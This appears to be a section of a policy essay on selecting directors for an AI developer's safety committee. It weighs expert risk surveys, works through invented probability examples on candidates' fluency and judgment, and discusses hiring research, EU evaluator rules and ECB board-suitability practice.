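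An evaluator could be excellent at judging a report and still not ask what it leaves out. Experience in more than one area of testing would be some reassurance, as would a candidate's account of a danger they once overlooked. Official requirements for evaluators may eventually make some of this easier to check.

### Whether choosing safety researchers assumes the danger is large

People mostly go into AI safety because they think AI is dangerous. An opponent could therefore argue that putting them on the board prejudges the question the board is supposed to examine, much as appointing people who built their careers on scaling would.

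Surveys of AI risk specialists suggest that they are very worried. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from fraud to AI systems with dangerous abilities. If companies and governments took no further measures, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and gave dangerous abilities a 21.5% chance.

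A catastrophe here could be either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so the figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction. They may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be more concerned than experts in general. Of the 272 experts, 163 were invited directly or recommended by colleagues, and only 20% of the people approached in those ways completed the survey. The rest apparently came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. The experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people may be particularly worried about the risks they have chosen to study.

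The entry requirements may have had a similar effect. Participants needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or an AI governance or safety organization, or at least three research contributions on AI governance and risk. Someone who had looked into the risks, decided they were exaggerated and gone back to other work might well not have qualified.

Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, half of whom put a risk at 20% and half at 4%, for an average of 12%. If 30% of the worried experts answer a survey and 10% of the others do, the survey's average will be 16%, which overstates the field's concern by a third even though everyone answered honestly. Appointing only people from safety organizations may bias a board in the same way, and a board has too few members for the bias to average out.

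People who don't specialize in risk are also concerned. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no ties to companies. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Surveys like this have problems with wording and with who replies, but they make it hard to dismiss the worry as peculiar to one profession.

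The charge is also wrong about what a safety researcher would do on the board. An airline can want a director who has investigated crashes without believing that its own aircraft are likely to crash, because knowing how crashes happen helps the director judge how large the danger is. An AI developer's board is in the same position as long as it is unsure how dangerous its next model is. A director who has studied how models fail should be better able to recognize good evidence that a model is safe.

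This works only if the director would accept such evidence. Safety researchers have a stake too, since their funding and standing depend partly on others taking the danger seriously. The pair of invented reports described earlier, one based on thorough tests and the other on weak ones, would help identify a candidate who rejects both. Selectors could also ask which test results would persuade the candidate to approve a release, and record the answer so the other directors can refer to it when the results come in.

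## Combining the evidence on a candidate and a board

A candidate's papers, forecasts, past objections and shareholdings are each evidence about a different part of their competence to oversee AI risk. Selectors have to combine this evidence, first to judge each candidate and then to choose people who would make a good board together.

### An invented example

Suppose there are 100 candidates, of whom 30 are technically fluent and 30 have good risk judgment. A strong research record is held by 80% of the fluent candidates and 10% of the rest, which makes 24 fluent record-holders and 7 others. The chance that a record-holder is fluent is therefore

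24 / (24 + 7) ≈ 0.77

The record reveals much less about judgment. Say that 35% of the good judges have a strong record, and so do 30% of the rest. The chance that a record-holder has good judgment is then

10.5 / (10.5 + 21) ≈ 0.33

which is barely higher than the 30% for candidates in general. (The two totals differ by half a person because the percentages are round numbers.)

If fluency and judgment are independent among record-holders, the chance of having both is 0.77 × 0.33, or about 26%. They may not be independent, since a good grasp of statistics probably helps with both. Depending on how much they overlap, the chance could range from 11% to 33%.

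A director chosen by the record alone would therefore usually lack at least one of the two qualities. The record is still a useful filter, because eight of the 31 candidates with the record have both qualities, compared with only about two of the other 69 if the qualities are also independent in that group.

Suppose the selector finds separate evidence of judgment, such as several years of accurate forecasts, that is three times as likely in a good judge as in a poor one. The odds that a record-holder has good judgment rise from 1:2 to 3:2, a 60% chance, and the chance of both qualities rises to 46%. The table compares this with the effect of more technical evidence from the oral examination described earlier, which 80% of fluent people and 10% of others would pass.

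| What the selector knows | Fluent | Good judgment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Strong record | 77% | 33% | 26% |
| Strong record, passed the examination | 96% | 33% | 32% |
| Strong record, separate evidence of judgment | 77% | 60% | 46% |
| No strong record, passed the examination, separate evidence of judgment | 43% | 54% | 24% |

Even if a selector were certain that a candidate with a strong record was fluent, the chance that the candidate had both fluency and judgment would be only 33%. A selector who has already seen a strong record should therefore spend most of the remaining time assessing judgment. A candidate without a strong record who does well on both the fluency and judgment tests is almost as good a prospect as one with a strong record about whom the selector knows nothing else.

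Strong records could also be commoner among poor judges. People who expect new technology to turn out well may be more likely to spend their lives building it, for instance. If 40% of the poor judges have a strong record and 30% of the good ones do, the chance that a record-holder has good judgment falls to

9 / (9 + 28) ≈ 0.24

and the same separate evidence would raise it only to 49%. The studies of eminent experts described earlier found weak relationships in both directions, so a selector should probably assume that a record reveals nothing about judgment either way.

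None of these figures account for whether candidates are independent of AI developers. If 60% of the candidates with a strong record and evidence of judgment had no ties to developers, the 46% would fall to about 28%, though some of the others could become eligible by selling their shares.

### What hiring research suggests

Nobody has measured whether evidence about a director can be three times as likely in a good judge as in a poor one, but psychologists have spent decades studying how well employers can predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, discuss estimates they published in 2022, which combine the results of many earlier studies.

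Years of job experience predicted performance very weakly, with an average correlation of 0.07. The more experienced of two workers would be the better performer only about 52% of the time. The correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers the same way. It was 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples (trying out part of the job) and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

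Most of these figures are lower than those in a well-known 1998 summary, which gave 0.18 for experience and 0.54 for work samples. Some of the changes come from newer data. Others come from a change in how researchers correct for limited data. Employers see only the performance of people they hired, who differ less from one another than applicants do. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier summaries often made a large correction for this difference where only a small one was justified. Other specialists dispute some of the revisions, particularly for tests of general mental ability.

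If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the correlations imply that a worker in the top 30% for experience has about a 33% chance of being in the top 30% for performance, the same as the record-holder's chance of good judgment in the invented example. For someone in the top 30% on a structured interview, the chance is about 48%. An interview result that high is about 2.2 times as likely in a top performer as in anyone else, so it alone would raise a record-holder's chance of good judgment from 33% to about 52%. A second, independent piece of evidence would have to be only 1.4 times as likely in a good judge as in anyone else to bring the combined ratio to three.

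These studies covered ordinary employees, whose performance is much easier to observe than a director's judgment about rare disasters. Years of experience also differ from a research record, since one person can publish more in five years than another does in thirty. The figures vary between workplaces too, and in about a tenth of settings the correlation for structured interviews would be below 0.18.

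The best predictors in this research were mostly specific to the job. For a director, the closest thing to a work sample is the earlier exercise with two invented safety reports. A structured interview could ask every candidate to describe a time when they delayed something their superiors wanted, what they knew then, and what happened afterward. The selector should decide beforehand what a good answer would contain, and then ask a former colleague whether the story is true. Many boards probably rely instead on an unstructured interview, such as an informal conversation over lunch.

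### What the EU asks of evaluators and advisers

The European Union has had to define expertise in frontier AI for two other jobs. Its *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), from 2025, is a voluntary guide to following the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called its safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier AI developers to test and secure their models.

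Under the code, a team that tests a model for a particular danger should combine technical expertise with knowledge of that danger. People can show either with a PhD, "peer-reviewed and recognised publications", equivalent research or engineering experience, a testing method that others have reviewed or widely use, or three years of directly relevant work. Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the danger, and must be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations" and able to protect confidential information. The code does not mention publications for outside evaluators.

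The European Commission, the EU's executive body, also had to choose 60 independent experts for a scientific panel that advises on enforcing the AI Act and warns of dangers from general-purpose models. Its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required candidates to have a PhD or equivalent experience, professional experience, and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model evaluation, cybersecurity or risk assessment methods.

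Neither document uses publication counts. Applicants to the panel sent a CV, a statement of up to two pages and a declaration of interests, and the Commission could ask for publications later. However, the call does not define "scientific impact", so an assessor short of time could have relied on citations. The Commission announced the members in June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* and described their experience as covering frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact.

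The panel's rules on independence are stricter than its rules on publications. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. The declaration of interests covers the previous five years and includes support for the candidate's research institution as well as for the candidate. The FDA policy described earlier did not count grants to an adviser's employer.

Boards could use these criteria to assess candidates for only part of a director's job. Evaluators report their findings and panel members give advice, but directors must also decide whether to accept a risk. Forecasting AI risks is one kind of expertise that could qualify someone for the panel, but the call has no question about the accuracy of candidates' past forecasts.

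The code also lets a developer go ahead without qualified outside evaluators if it searched early and still couldn't find any, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the danger is acceptable. Similarly, a board that can't find enough fluent directors could require stronger test results before it approves a release.

### Three possible requirements for a board

A developer could require every director to have a strong research record, require at least one to have it, or require only that the board as a whole have the right mix of qualities.

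In the invented example, if every member of a five-seat committee needed a strong record, nearly four of the five would be fluent on average. But there would be a 13% chance that none of them had good judgment, or 25% if strong records are more common among poor judges. Selectors could also test for judgment, but they would have difficulty finding enough record-holders who passed. If 60% of good judges and 20% of poor ones passed the test, about ten of the 31 record-holders would pass. If half of those had disqualifying ties to AI developers, five people would be left for five seats, and all of them would have to accept. Without the record requirement, 32 of the 100 candidates would pass the judgment test.

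A committee drawn from one profession may also share that profession's blind spots. *When experts become liabilities*, the study of small American banks by Almandoz and Tilcsik mentioned earlier, defined experts as directors who had spent most of their careers in banking. It found that too many of them could be harmful when rapid growth or an unpredictable market created uncertainty, and a frontier AI developer has both. But small banks are not much like AI developers, and in a blog post about the study, *Experts on corporate boards*, Almandoz and Tilcsik described it as one of the first on the possible harm from expertise in such groups.

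Requiring only one director to have a research record would be much easier, and would resemble the rule on financial experts for audit committees. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would already meet this requirement, but Anthropic's outside directors would not. In the example, however, a director with a record has a 23% chance of not being fluent, and the other directors might be unable to tell. Even a fluent director would have nobody on the board to check their reasoning. If three directors have records, the chance that at least two are fluent is about 87%.

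Requiring a mix of qualities seems best, but fluency, judgment and independence don't combine across a board in the same way. Directors can share some of their fluency, because someone who understands a flaw in a test can explain it to the others. Judgment is harder to share. If only one member of a five-person committee judges risk well, the others can outvote that member every time. Independence can't be shared at all, because one director's lack of shares doesn't offset another's $2 million stake. A reasonable rule for five seats might therefore require at least two fluent directors, at least three with good evidence of judgment, and none with a large stake in the outcome.

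This rule is harder to check than a list of publications, and a company could abuse it by claiming that any group of well-connected people has a good mix. Selectors would need to write down which quality each director is meant to bring and the evidence for it.

### Collective suitability

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, already assesses whether a bank's board as a whole has the knowledge, skills and experience to understand the bank's activities and main risks. It calls this collective suitability. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) lists 13 areas that a board should generally understand, from accounting to information technology. The ECB wants enough members with knowledge of each area to discuss and challenge decisions about it, so one expert in an area isn't enough.

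The ECB recommends that banks use a suitability matrix, a table showing what each member knows. When a bank proposes a new director, it has to identify the board's gaps and explain how far the candidate would fill them. For instance, if the only member who understands a specialized part of the business is retiring, the bank could explain how the replacement covers it.

A matrix for an invented AI safety committee might look like this:

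| Member | Can question a test report | Evidence of good risk judgment | Ties to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning professor | Yes | None yet | None |
| Former model evaluator | Yes | Strong | Founded a group that tests its models |
| Former chief risk officer of a bank | No | Strong | None |
| Physician who oversaw drug trials | Partly | Strong | None |
| Lawyer | No | Some | None |

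If the evaluator has to sit out a decision that depends on her former group's tests, only the professor can fully question the report, so the committee is less balanced than it looks. The next appointment should therefore go to someone fluent, even if a more distinguished person with other strengths is available. A selector who looked at the candidates without the matrix might easily miss this.

Even when a board is collectively suitable, each member still has to learn. The ECB also assesses members individually, and expects each to understand and discuss areas that a colleague leads. If a serious failure comes to light, having done nothing about it may count against directors when they seek certain senior posts, even if someone else was responsible for the area.

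The EU's securities and banking regulators have proposed updating the guidelines behind this system. The areas a board should cover in their draft (ESMA and EBA, 2026) include the requirements of the AI Act and experience of building a culture in which directors challenge decisions. Consultation on the draft closed in May. The Luxembourg bankers' association (ABBL) warned in *Governance matters because trust matters* against expecting every director to become an expert in every technical field. That seems right, although banks have an interest in lighter rules.

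The draft also distinguishes being independent, which means having no ties that could influence a director, from independence of mind, which is a habit of questioning proposals and resisting groupthink. A person can have no ties and still agree with everything. ESMA and EBA want banks to judge independence of mind partly by how the person has behaved in the past, and a selector at an AI developer could do the same by asking about a candidate's earlier objections. The draft's approach to shares looks too lenient for AI. It would treat a large economic interest as a possible conflict, but would not assume that owning shares in the bank alone affects a director's independence of mind.

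It isn't clear how much such rules achieve. German bank boards became only slightly more competent after legislation meant to improve them. A bank can overstate its directors' expertise in a matrix, just as companies relabeled existing directors as financial experts. AI developers have no equivalent of the ECB to question what they write, so an outside reviewer would have to check the evidence behind each entry.

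### Signs of a bad choice

Even careful selectors will make mistakes, and some of these become visible only once the board is at work.

The other directors may start deferring to the one machine learning expert. Gesser and colleagues, who raised this concern, add that over time it may give the others less reason to learn about AI themselves. They cite no data, but the private estimates suggested earlier would make deference easy to spot. Suppose that, before the discussion, the directors put the chance of serious harm at 1%, 3%, 4%, 6% and 8%, and the expert's figure is the 1%. Afterward, everyone writes 1%. The expert may have had a good argument if this happens once, but if it happens at six meetings in a row, one person is in effect running the board. The chair can ask the expert to speak last and have another director present the case against the expert's view. The longer-term remedy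 is a second director fluent in machine learning, preferably from a different part of the field.

Another bad sign is that the questions stay technical. A committee might spend 90 minutes on whether 50 attempts per task were enough, then five minutes on whether a 2% chance of a dangerous model is acceptable. The technical discussion is useful, but it can't settle how much danger to impose on the public. Some directors with highly specialized knowledge, including AI experts, also become passive outside their own subject unless someone invites them to speak, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Motivations and Thinking Style*. The chair could reserve part of the meeting for the decision itself and ask every director, including the expert, to say who would be harmed if the tests were wrong, whether the company could undo the harm, and what a month's delay would achieve.

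A committee that never delays anything is harder to interpret. Executives who expect tough questions may fix problems before they propose a release, in which case a lack of delays would be a sign of success. The committee may also, by chance, have seen no proposals that deserved a delay. If one proposal in ten deserves one, a good committee has a 28% chance of seeing 12 in a row that don't (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). The chance falls to 4% after 30 proposals, but at four major releases a year, reaching 30 would take more than seven years.

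In September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns. This is encouraging evidence about the researchers, but it doesn't show that directors would have stopped the release if the staff had been satisfied.

A committee can check whether it is too lenient without waiting seven years. Before each set of tests, it can write down which results would make it delay the release. If it gets those results and approves the release anyway, it should record its reasons, and an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality should read them once a year. The first such approval may be justified, but if the committee keeps making them, whoever appoints the directors should replace some directors, however strong their research records are.
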